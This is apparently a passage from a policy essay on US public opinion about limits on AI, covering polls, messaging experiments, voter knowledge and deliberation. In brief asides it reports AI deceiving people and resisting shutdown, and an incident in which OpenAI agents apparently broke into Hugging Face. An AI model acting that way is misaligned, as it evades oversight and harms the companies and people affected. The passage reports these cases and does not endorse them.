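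The institute also tested its own wording by asking about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for having standards rather than no regulation. Excluding people who were unsure, the range is 72% to 91%. The label mattered more to Democrats, of whom 64% supported a formal safety review but only 56% supported national-security testing. Among Republicans, 66% supported the review and 65% supported the testing.

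Wording matters most on the question of whether states may pass their own AI laws. *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge*, from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, reported in December 2025 that voters supported letting states do so by 57% to 24%. When the AI Policy Institute offered a middle option, letting states regulate until Congress acts, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked who should take the lead on regulation, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states. Campaigners on either side could cite one of these polls, but someone can want Congress to lead and still object if it stops the states from acting in the meantime.

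Verasight let people tick any number of policies from a list. The most popular, ticked by 39.9%, was a tax whose proceeds would go to the public as a dividend. Support for a policy can evidently look much lower when people choose from a list than when a pollster asks them to agree or disagree with it. The result is also some evidence against the prediction that voters prefer ceilings to taxes, although light users in Alesina and Passarelli's model can prefer a tax if they get the revenue back.

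### Naming a price

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Higher prices would affect users more directly. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, presented 1,202 adults with the argument that AI businesses would pass the cost of compulsory testing on to consumers and that the public could lose many of AI's benefits. Sixty percent found this argument convincing, yet 79% supported the testing, so at least 39% found the argument convincing and still wanted the tests.

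The argument didn't include a figure, though. "Costs passed on to consumers" could mean a few cents or the end of free chatbots, and opponents of a real law would pick the most alarming figure they could defend. A survey that randomly varied the stated cost would show how quickly support falls as the cost rises.

Heavy users of AI offer an indirect test, because they would lose the most if services became more expensive or improved more slowly. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of them thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who don't use AI. The gap is in the direction the voting models predict, but it is small. People may also use AI heavily because they trust it, so self-interest may explain only part of the gap.

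Price might matter more to poorer voters. In the Maryland survey, support for compulsory testing was 72% among people with incomes below $30,000 and 87% among those with incomes above $150,000. Jones's model predicts a gap in this direction. The gap could also reflect education, because support was 75% among people with a high-school education or less and 93% among those with postgraduate degrees.

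None of these surveys asked directly whether people would accept a limit on AI if it meant China took the lead. The closest question concerned a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without a human decision. The Maryland researchers gave respondents the argument that countries or terrorist groups outside the treaty would gain an advantage, and that AI weapons would be more accurate and save soldiers' lives. Although 60% found this convincing, 74% still favoured the treaty.

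Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,610 registered voters for the same programme in February 2024 and found 81% support for the treaty. That support then fell more than support for any of the domestic proposals that were in both surveys, which may mean that voters are more sensitive to foreign rivals than to costs at home. But the later survey covered all adults, not just registered voters, and a weapons treaty differs a good deal from a limit on training commercial models.

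### After hearing both sides

The Maryland programme calls its method a policymaking simulation. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal and rate arguments for and against it before giving their final answer. Experts from both sides check the text beforehand. Respondents rated ten arguments about compulsory testing of AI used in important decisions, such as loans, hiring and medical insurance.

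| Argument | Side | Convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | For | 84% | 40% |
| AI errors have already done irreversible harm | For | 84% | 47% |
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | For | 83% | 39% |
| Companies have used AI to harm customers for profit | For | 82% | 45% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse | For | 77% | 33% |
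| Officials would build their own bias into the tests | Against | 69% | 25% |
| Industry can deal with the risks faster | Against | 64% | 22% |
| Existing laws already cover the harm | Against | 62% | 20% |
| Caution slows innovation and raises prices | Against | 60% | 20% |
| Companies lose customers if they harm them | Against | 59% | 19% |

Every argument against testing convinced a majority, and the most convincing one was about distrust of officials rather than cost. Main and Baird's explanation for why taxes are unpopular also depended on people doubting that the government would use its power well. An industry campaign might therefore do better by attacking the regulator than by defending AI.

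Even so, 79% supported testing at the end and 20% opposed it. Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Only 70% rated it above 5, so at least 9% of respondents supported testing but found it tolerable at best. Independents were the least enthusiastic. They supported testing by 63% to 37%, and only 52% rated it above 5.

The Maryland survey had no comparison group that answered without reading the arguments, so it can't show how many minds the debate changed. The AI Policy Institute gives a rough comparison, because it asked about mandatory testing before release without a debate. Among people with an opinion, 85% supported testing in its poll and 80% in the Maryland survey. The 5-point difference might mean that hearing the other side in full lowered support only slightly, but the two questions covered different kinds of AI and were asked ten months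 apart. Both organisations also recruited people through Cint, a supplier of online panels, so their results may share any bias in those panels.

Overall support for testing barely changed between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, but the parties moved in opposite directions.

| Proposal | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | 76% | 84% | 88% | 81% |
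| Government audits | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data | 67% | 77% | 81% | 76% |

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. People may trust a government agency more when their own party runs it. If so, opponents of a limit can always look for support among voters whose party is out of power, but they would gain little overall as long as voters in the president's party become more supportive of the limit.

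The programme came closest to asking about frontier AI in 2024, when Kull and colleagues asked about an international agency that would inspect large-scale AI projects and check, among other things, that human operators could always shut them down. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Sam Altman had both called for such an agency. The briefing included experts who shared fears about AI and others who called those fears unrealistic. The agency had the support of 77% of respondents.

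These results show that support can survive a fair debate. In a real campaign, nobody balances the arguments or checks them for accuracy, and one side may be able to repeat its case far more often.

### Near the bottom of the list

A majority can want a limit and still not vote for it if AI has low salience, meaning it has little effect on how people vote. Between 6 and 12 July 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss. The economy came first with 29%, followed by government ethics with 9% and immigration with 7%. Fewer than 4% named AI.

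Suppose that 78 of 100 voters prefer standards but only 4 choose a candidate based on AI. A candidate who opposes standards risks losing at most 4 votes and might gain as many with a better plan for the cost of living. Those 4 votes could still decide a close race, particularly if the other 96 split evenly.

Politicians' staff seem to have reached a similar view. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. In Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), eight issues account for 95% of likely voters' answers about which issue is most important, and AI is not one of them. This is weaker evidence, because people rarely pick an issue that a pollster doesn't offer.

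Pew finished its interviews before the Hugging Face break-in became public, so its result can't show whether that incident raised AI's rank. But voters in the September poll for Alex Bores's organisation ranked AI last of 13 issues. No pollster appears to have repeated a ranking question through 2026, so small changes could easily have gone unnoticed. A lack of news doesn't explain the low rank, because 68% of adults in Verasight's June survey had seen news about AI at least weekly.

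Opinion did move on data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to building them locally rose by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI stayed about the same. Unlike a training run, a data centre is a visible building with neighbours, a planning application and public hearings. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. They may be right, but that result doesn't show which part of AI people will vote on.

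### What happens when a politician takes up AI?

Parties could raise AI's salience by campaigning on it, but they rarely do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested why with a preregistered experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024.

Everyone first answered questions about themselves, their politics and what they expected AI and automation to do to jobs. A random 3,304 of them then went straight to the policy questions. The others read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician and had to answer questions about its content correctly before they could continue. There were three versions:

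- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave two reasons, and chose policies from a list of nine. They could also choose one of three petitions, which matched the three statements, or refuse to sign any. At the end, a link took them to their chosen petition on Change.org, a real petition website.

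Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change, in percentage points, that each statement caused.

| Statement | Want intervention | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

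The balanced statement made people more likely to want action but less likely to act themselves. The fall in willingness to sign came mainly from people who had no clear opinion about AI beforehand. Reading that the future was uncertain may have persuaded them that the issue mattered without helping them choose a side.

The statements also pulled people towards the middle, because the optimistic one mostly affected pessimists and the pessimistic one mostly affected optimists. Battiston and colleagues think this helps to explain the parties' silence. Parties look for issues that motivate their own supporters and divide them from their opponents' supporters, but the statements had the opposite effect. Parties also can't be sure who will win and lose from AI, so they don't know whose votes to seek. And the pessimistic statement didn't increase support for protective policies such as redistribution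 any more than the optimistic one did, although it increased support for a robot tax more.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than this result, because only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign petitions. A campaign for strict limits would sound more like the pessimistic statement, which raised demand for intervention the most and did not measurably reduce that willingness. The experiment was also about jobs and automation, not dangerous frontier models, and it took place almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in.

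The survey's most sobering result is that almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. Some people may have given up because the link came at the end of a long survey, but the petition required only a click and a signature, much less effort than most campaigns ask of their supporters.

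The effects on opinion didn't last either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or which policies they preferred. A single advertisement is therefore unlikely to build or undermine support for limits, but a campaign that repeats its message for months might.

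### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want public pressure for AI regulation because they think officials and lobbyists decide policy when voters pay little attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that to build this pressure, campaigners should talk about harm close to home rather than human extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so AI improving itself ever faster seems unrealistic to them. And they engage less with dangers that they can't connect to their own lives. A chatbot that harms a teenager is easier to imagine, and people tend to judge events that come easily to mind as more likely. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until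 August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction was the weakest theme overall and among the two weakest for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

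This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them changes a vote. The extinction messages could all have increased support for limits and still come last. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

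Trippenbach and his colleagues also work in advocacy. They belong to the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which looks for people who will respond to warnings about AI and take civic action. Their aim doesn't invalidate the test, because campaigners have good reason to find out what works. This group also reached a conclusion that many people worried about extinction would rather not hear.

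A later set of focus groups suggests that the two kinds of warning can work together. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports how conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk in July and August. The sequence that worked best with all of them began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and then to catastrophe. The break-in gave campaigners a real event to put between everyday harms and extinction. However, focus groups are too small to show how the whole electorate would react.

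A campaign's message could also change which limit voters demand. People who worry about jobs may want a tax on automation, and parents may want age checks on chatbots. Neither would do much about a dangerous training run. A campaign could therefore make AI matter more to voters without producing a limit on frontier models.

### What would lower the estimate?

The low salience of AI reduces what politicians gain by limiting it, as does the gap between promised and actual signatures, but low salience isn't a reason to think that fewer people want limits. The weak performance of messages about extinction isn't a reason to think so either, because people can support a safety standard for more ordinary reasons.

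The Annenberg result lowers the estimate of support from nearly 80% to about two-thirds, because it counts people who are satisfied with the present rules. The lukewarm ratings in the Maryland survey suggest that some of the remaining support is weak. Evidence that support collapses once people see a specific price or a Chinese lead would lower the estimate much further.

In the Annenberg figures, 68% support more regulation. More than 20 of those 68 points, or roughly three supporters in ten, would have to change sides before a majority opposed it. The optimistic statement in Battiston's experiment reduced demand for intervention by 2.6 points, about an eighth of that shift, and the effect had disappeared two months later.

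## Does it matter that most voters know little about AI?

Few of the people in these majorities could explain how a chatbot works, but in two large surveys, people who knew more about AI wanted more regulation. That is evidence against the objection that voters fear AI because they don't understand it and would accept looser limits if they were better informed. People who know little about AI can also overlook its dangers as easily as exaggerate them.

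### What people get right and wrong

People judge their own knowledge badly, so the best evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research quizzed 2,301 American adults. Mishra (2026) reanalysed their data in *How do people think AI works?* In April 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT). Lundgren and Tallberg asked everyone in their seven-country survey three factual questions.

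| Question | When and where | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| What do AI chatbots do? | August 2025, US | 86% |
| What does it mean that an AI "hallucinates"? | August 2025, US | 51% |
| How did AI systems learn to write? | August 2025, US | 39% |
| What does "LLM" stand for? | April 2026, US | 34% |
| What is a chatbot doing when it answers you? | August 2025, US | 28% |
| Three basic questions, all correct | December 2025, seven countries | 23% |

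The three questions in the last row were fairly easy. In one, people had to pick the AI application from a list that also contained a car engine, a USB drive and an electric pencil sharpener. In the others, they had to recognise Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI. But about four in ten respondents failed the survey's attention check, so some wrong answers may have come from people who weren't reading.

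In the American quiz, 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten replies, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. Using AI doesn't seem to correct these mistakes. Among regular users, only 27% knew what a chatbot does when it answers, and 44% chose the database. Mishra worries that people who imagine a database will trust whatever the chatbot tells them.

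The quiz counted "guessing what words should come next" as the right answer, which some specialists would dispute. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) includes "next-token prediction" in its list (a token is a word or part of one). The database answer is wrong on either view, but the dispute shows how hard it is to write a fair test of AI knowledge.

Few people seem to get their picture of AI from films. When pollsters asked Americans in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, chatbots were the most common answer and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026).

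Voters choosing a limit need to know what AI can do more than how it works. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey that asked 2,000 American adults whether AI already had each of 16 abilities. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate. Just under half said that it can already deceive people, and even fewer said that it can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. The institute counts "yes" as the correct answer to both questions. People who get these two wrong probably think AI is safer than it is.

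### Why learning about AI seldom pays

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that it is often sensible for voters to stay uninformed. Learning takes time, and it changes the outcome only if the voter's own ballot decides the election. Suppose p is the chance of that, B is what the right limit on AI is worth to her, and C is the value of the time she would need to learn which limit is right. Learning is worthwhile only if p × B is greater than C. Economists call the resulting lack of knowledge rational ignorance.

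Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that in the 2008 presidential election an average American's vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. If AI were the only issue in a similar election, and the right limit were worth $10,000 to a voter, learning how to vote would be worth about a sixtieth of a cent to her. Ten hours of reading would cost her $250 if she valued her time at $25 an hour. The right limit would have to be worth $15 billion to her for the reading to be worth the time.

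The result is very different if she also cares about other people. If the right limit is worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it is worth about $5,700 to the country. The ten hours are worthwhile even if she values a stranger's gain only a twentieth as much as her own. Downs's argument is therefore strongest for voters who think only of themselves. Many Americans evidently think of others too, because more of them call AI bad for society than bad for them personally.

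Rational ignorance explains part of the pattern in the quizzes. Knowing what a chatbot can do is useful regardless of who wins the next election, and 86% of people know. But chatbot users would also benefit from knowing that chatbots can make things up, and Mishra found that only 49% of users knew this, compared with 52% of non-users. Some of the ignorance must have causes other than a lack of incentive.

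### Can many weak guesses add up to a good decision?

A majority can be right more often than its individual members. Condorcet proved this in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem. The theorem assumes that a yes-or-no question has a right answer, that everyone wants that answer to win, and that each voter independently has the same chance of finding it. If three voters are each right 51% of the time, all three are right 13.3% of the time and exactly two are right 38.2% of the time, so the majority is right 51.5% of the time.

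| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

If each of 1,001 voters has a 51% chance of being right, about 510 are right on average. That number typically varies by about 16 in either direction, so it usually reaches the 501 needed for a majority. If each voter's chance is 49%, the average is about 490, and the majority is usually wrong. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right in the first case and more likely to be wrong in the second.

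A voter who has never heard of a large language model may still be right that companies should test their products before selling them, so the quizzes don't show which column applies to AI. But they do show that people can do worse than chance. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes a 2021 test in which 1,547 American adults answered 20 true-or-false questions about AI and needed 12 correct answers to pass. Someone who tossed a coin for every question would have about a 25% chance of passing. Only 16% of the adults passed, which suggests that many shared the same misconceptions (or left questions unanswered, if the test allowed it).

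### When voters make the same mistake

Condorcet's result depends heavily on voters judging independently. Suppose 50 of the 1,001 voters all copy the same commentator, who is right 51% of the time, just as they were. Each voter is still as accurate as before, but the majority's chance of being right falls from 74% to 58%. When the commentator is wrong, all 50 are wrong together, and the other 951 voters usually don't favor the right answer by enough to outweigh them. If everyone copied the commentator, the majority would be right only 51% of the time, however large the electorate.

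Voters learn about AI from much the same news stories, films and products, so their errors, such as the belief in the database that 45% hold, are unlikely to be independent.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' errors about economics also tend to go in predictable directions. Using a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 economists the same questions, he estimated what the public would believe if people had an economist's training but kept their own incomes, job security and political views. These estimates still differed greatly from what people actually believed, and he calls the differences biases. He thinks people underestimate the benefits of saving labour and are too pessimistic about the economy. A voter has little reason to correct such beliefs, because she loses nothing by voting on them.

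Both biases would lead to overly strict limits on AI, since AI saves labour and pessimists expect that to end badly. However, Caplan's data are about economics, so they can't show whether people exaggerate the chance that an AI system breaks into a company or helps someone build a weapon.

### Staying at home, or following someone who knows

An uninformed voter may do best not to vote. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explain why in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996). In a simplified version of their argument, there are two voters, Ivan and Una, who both want the right decision on a proposed limit. Ivan knows whether the limit is a good idea, and Una doesn't. A coin toss settles a tie. Una's vote matters only if she disagrees with Ivan, in which case she is wrong and gives the wrong side an even chance of winning. So even if she is 90% sure, she does better to abstain and let Ivan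 decide.

If a third voter, Pat, opposes limits regardless of the facts, Una should instead vote for the limit, even if she knows nothing about it. If the limit is a good idea, Ivan votes for it, Pat votes against it, and Una's vote breaks the tie. If it's a bad idea, Ivan and Pat outvote her, so her vote does no harm. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that, similarly, some uninformed voters in a large electorate should vote to cancel out the committed voters, and the rest should abstain.

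The advice to abstain also assumes that Ivan wants what Una wants. If he knows so much about AI because he works for a developer and owns its shares, he may want a looser limit than she would with the same knowledge. Una might then reasonably prefer her own uncertain judgement to his expert one.

Voters can also borrow knowledge from people they trust. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated ballot measures about insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls and reported the results in *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994). Some voters knew almost nothing about what the measures said but knew which ones the insurance industry supported. They voted much as the well-informed voters did.

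That shortcut worked because the insurers' interests were obvious, so a voter who wanted cheaper insurance could vote against whatever they supported. AI companies' interests are less obvious because they oppose some rules and ask for others. A company that asks for regulation may be trying to protect the public, hold back its rivals or get relief from a race it dislikes. A voter therefore learns less from OpenAI's support for a bill than from the insurers' support for a ballot measure. Companies can also pay for advertisements that hide who paid for them.

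The people who most need a reliable source may also choose a bad one. When the Future of Life Institute asked in its survey who should decide whether and how to develop expert-level AI, the top choice was international scientific organisations among high and moderate scorers, but the technology companies developing it among low scorers. Among all adults, one in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

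Many people probably adopt their party's position. That could help explain why support for compulsory testing rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats in the Maryland surveys after the presidency changed hands. Changes in what voters knew about testing seem unlikely to explain these opposite shifts.

### Two errors can cancel out

The jury theorem assumes there is one right answer that everybody wants. In the 100-person example, owners and non-owners want different limits, so even a perfectly informed majority can choose badly for society as a whole.

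Suppose that the owners take half of the benefit of AI, and that everyone else sees only a fraction b of the true harm. A non-owner weighs half of the benefit against the harm she can see, so her favourite level of development, on the scale from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no limit), is:

x = 1 − 0.4b/0.5 = 1 − 0.8b

| Share of the true harm that voters see (b) | Level the majority chooses | Net value to society |
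|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 |
| A quarter | 0.8 | 32 |
| Half | 0.6 | 36 |
| Three-quarters | 0.4 | 32 |
| All | 0.2 | 20 |
| One and a quarter times the true harm | 0 (a ban) | 0 |

Voters who see half of the harm set the limit at 0.6, which is the social optimum. They ignore the half of the benefit that goes to owners and half of the harm, so the two errors cancel out. Voters who see the harm correctly set the limit at 0.2, which is no better for society than no limit.

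The errors cancel exactly only if voters happen to see the same fraction of the harm as they receive of the benefit. If everyone shared the benefit equally, voters who saw half of the harm would choose a limit of 0.8, which is too loose. Voters can also misjudge who gets the benefit. If they saw all of the harm but believed that the owners took 20% of the benefit when the true share was 50%, they would choose 0.5, which is close to the optimum.

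The example shows that informing voters doesn't always bring their limit closer to the best one, or always loosen it. The effect depends on what mistake they are making now. This isn't a good argument for keeping voters uninformed, though. Each non-owner is 0.08 worse off at 0.6 than at 0.2, so the result that is better for society harms the people who were misled. Giving them a share of the profits would also bring their choice closer to the optimum, without deceiving them.

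### Do people who know more want looser limits?

In the Future of Life Institute survey, people who knew more about what AI can do were more cautious. The institute groups people who think companies should never develop a technology with those who would allow it only after someone confirms that it can be controlled and made safe.

| | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
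| Expert-level AI: never, or only once proven safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Superhuman AI: never, or only once proven safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

High scorers were also more impressed by the chance of curing diseases, so they weren't simply hostile to AI. They found both the promises and the dangers more convincing, and still favored caution.

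Part of this pattern comes from how the institute built its test. Respondents scored higher if they answered that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, and anyone who believes that has a reason to be cautious. Education may also explain some of the gap, because 53% of high scorers had a college degree, compared with 22% of low scorers.

People who rated their own knowledge highly gave very different answers. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of low scorers. Respondents could support several approaches at once, and even more of the self-described experts supported regulating AI like medicines. Researchers who relied on self-ratings could therefore conclude that knowledge makes people more relaxed about AI, while those who tested knowledge would conclude the opposite.

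Lundgren and Tallberg used a more neutral test and also found that people who knew more wanted more regulation. After adjusting for age, education, income, country, trust and how risky people think AI is, respondents who got all three questions right scored 0.26 higher on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether AI requires regulation. The effect is modest, well below the difference of about 0.66 between people with high and low education. Inattention could explain some of it, since people who rush through a survey get quiz questions wrong and may also choose answers near the middle of a scale.

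People who got all three knowledge questions right preferred governments to technology firms more strongly than everyone else did, but their preference for safety over innovation was about the same. If ignorance were the main reason people put safety first, the better-informed group should have cared less about safety.

### What happens when people learn something new

Comparing people who know more with people who know less can't prove that knowledge changed anyone's mind, though experiments come closer. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier studies and concludes that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as misuse of AI in surveillance or discrimination in automated decisions. This is unsurprising, since people who hear only about risks are getting one side of the argument. Some voters may also be asking for rules they already have,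 since, according to the same review, few people know much about existing laws such as the EU's AI Act.

By contrast, in an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, people became more supportive of using AI after they learned about concrete uses of it in decision-making. The experiment, which appears in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* listings, included surveys before and after people learned about these uses, and a control group for comparison.

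The two results are compatible, since someone can want hospitals to use AI and also want the law to require testing first. In the 100-person example, learning about uses raises a voter's estimate of the benefit, and learning about risks raises her estimate of the harm. Her preferred limit will become looser or stricter depending on which she hears more about.

Deliberative polls try to avoid that problem by giving people both sides. The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers first poll a random sample of citizens. They then give participants balanced reading material that experts have checked, bring them together in small groups with a moderator, let them question experts who disagree with each other, and poll them again. Participants usually know more at the end, and their average opinion often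 shifts a lot. On complicated policy questions, supporters of different parties can move closer together.

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method to have 503 people in the United States and India discuss AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine and finance. They became open to those uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask for approval before completing an action. This resembles the ordinary polls, in which people preferred standards to both a ban and no regulation.

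The lab ran this forum with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Academics and civil-society groups checked the briefing materials, which should have reduced any slant. But participants discussed how companies should design and deploy agents, not whether a law should stop companies from training a more powerful model. Whoever sets the agenda can leave out the strictest options even if the briefing materials are unbiased.

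A month earlier, the lab had organised a deliberation on Colorado's AI law with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* also lists control groups of 273 and 67, which are useful because opinion can change over the weeks of a study for reasons unrelated to the discussion. But the groups are small. In a simple comparison of final answers between participants and controls, a difference of less than about 9 points nationally, or 18 in Colorado, could easily be due to chance. Another limitation is that the Colorado law covers algorithms that help decide things like who gets a job or a home, not frontier models.

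A citizens' assembly goes further by asking its members to write proposals. In French-speaking Switzerland, the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, surveyed 734 residents and brought together 40 randomly selected citizens. *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that they made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. These are closer to safety standards than to a ceiling or a ban. The selection began with 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, so the 40 who took part may have been unusually interested in AI or unusually willing to give up their time.

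Discussion has a drawback in Condorcet's terms, because people who talk to one another no longer make independent errors. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people express during a discussion strongly predicts how their group's opinion then shifts. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when their arguments were new. This suggests that people respond to good reasons, though some may be going along with their group.

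To estimate how much this drawback matters, suppose that 1,001 voters, each right 51% of the time, meet in 91 groups of 11. If everyone in a group ends up with the same opinion, there are only 91 independent judgements. To keep the majority's accuracy at 74%, discussion has to raise each group's chance of being right from 51% to a little over 53%. Any real gain in knowledge should be enough, unless the briefing misleads all the groups in the same way.

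None of these deliberations shows how strict a limit on frontier AI an informed public would choose. The Maryland surveys come closer, since most people still supported compulsory testing after hearing both sides. In 2026 the same programme chose some proposals that both parties had supported after a briefing, including some on AI, and reused them in national and battleground surveys. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that, on every topic, most of these proposals again had support from both parties in each place surveyed. If the new respondents answered without the long briefing, as seems likely, the briefing didn't create the agreement.

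### Experts disagree about the danger too

A comparison of the public with AI experts gives some support to the view that voters worry too much. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study of American voters and AI experts in which both groups favoured regulation, but voters thought risks to society as a whole were more likely and more damaging than experts did. By Caplan's method, this difference would count as a public bias towards strict limits. But the surveys that tested ordinary people's knowledge found that those who knew more wanted more regulation, which suggests the opposite.

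The conflict may arise partly because AI experts have more at stake than Caplan's economists did. In the Future of Life Institute survey, people who work in AI or machine learning were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. They may know that the risks are smaller than other people think, or they may not want a law that threatens their jobs. We can't tell which from their answers alone. People who fear AI may also avoid careers in it, which would make the experts more optimistic even if expertise had no effect on opinion.

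Experts don't agree either. In the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher's estimate of existential risk changed with the wording of the question, and in Jones's model a small difference in estimated risk can decide whether a person wants a ban. So two researchers who had read the same papers could vote on opposite sides.

A voter could therefore learn everything that experts agree on and still not know how strict the limit should be. She would know, for example, that chatbots don't look up answers in a database, but she would have to choose between competing guesses about how dangerous AI is.

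Even outside experts can't get some of the relevant facts. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. Nobody outside the company, whether an expert or a voter who had read a lot about AI, could have considered that evidence when deciding how strictly the law should control testing.

Voters can still draw conclusions from what a company chooses not to publish. In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman independently showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods tend to reveal it. Suppose three laboratories' models have a 1%, 5% and 10% chance of causing a disaster, and each laboratory can prove its figure. The safest publishes its result. Voters then assume that the other two have an average risk of 7.5%, so the laboratory at 5% publishes too, and only the most dangerous has a reason to stay silent.

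This reasoning fails if outsiders can't check the figures, or if a laboratory doesn't know its own risk. The first problem gives voters reason to support independent testing and compulsory incident reports, even if they don't know the right ceiling. The second is harder to fix. OpenAI had warning signs but presumably didn't expect its agents to break into another company, so even complete openness might not have warned voters.

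## What has happened when such limits were put to a vote?

Some Americans voted on AI in 2026. In a few races for Congress, they could choose a candidate who had made AI safety a central promise. In about 40 local votes, they decided whether companies could build the data centres that AI runs on. The local votes went almost entirely against data centres, but the races for Congress are much harder to interpret. No country appears to have held a referendum on training frontier AI. The nearest subject with a long record is nuclear power, on which Europeans have been voting since 1978.

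### A primary about AI safety

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026 was close to a vote on frontier AI. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's transparency law for AI developers. He promised compulsory reporting, independent safety tests for frontier models and plans for a possible kill switch. Micah Lasher beat him by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

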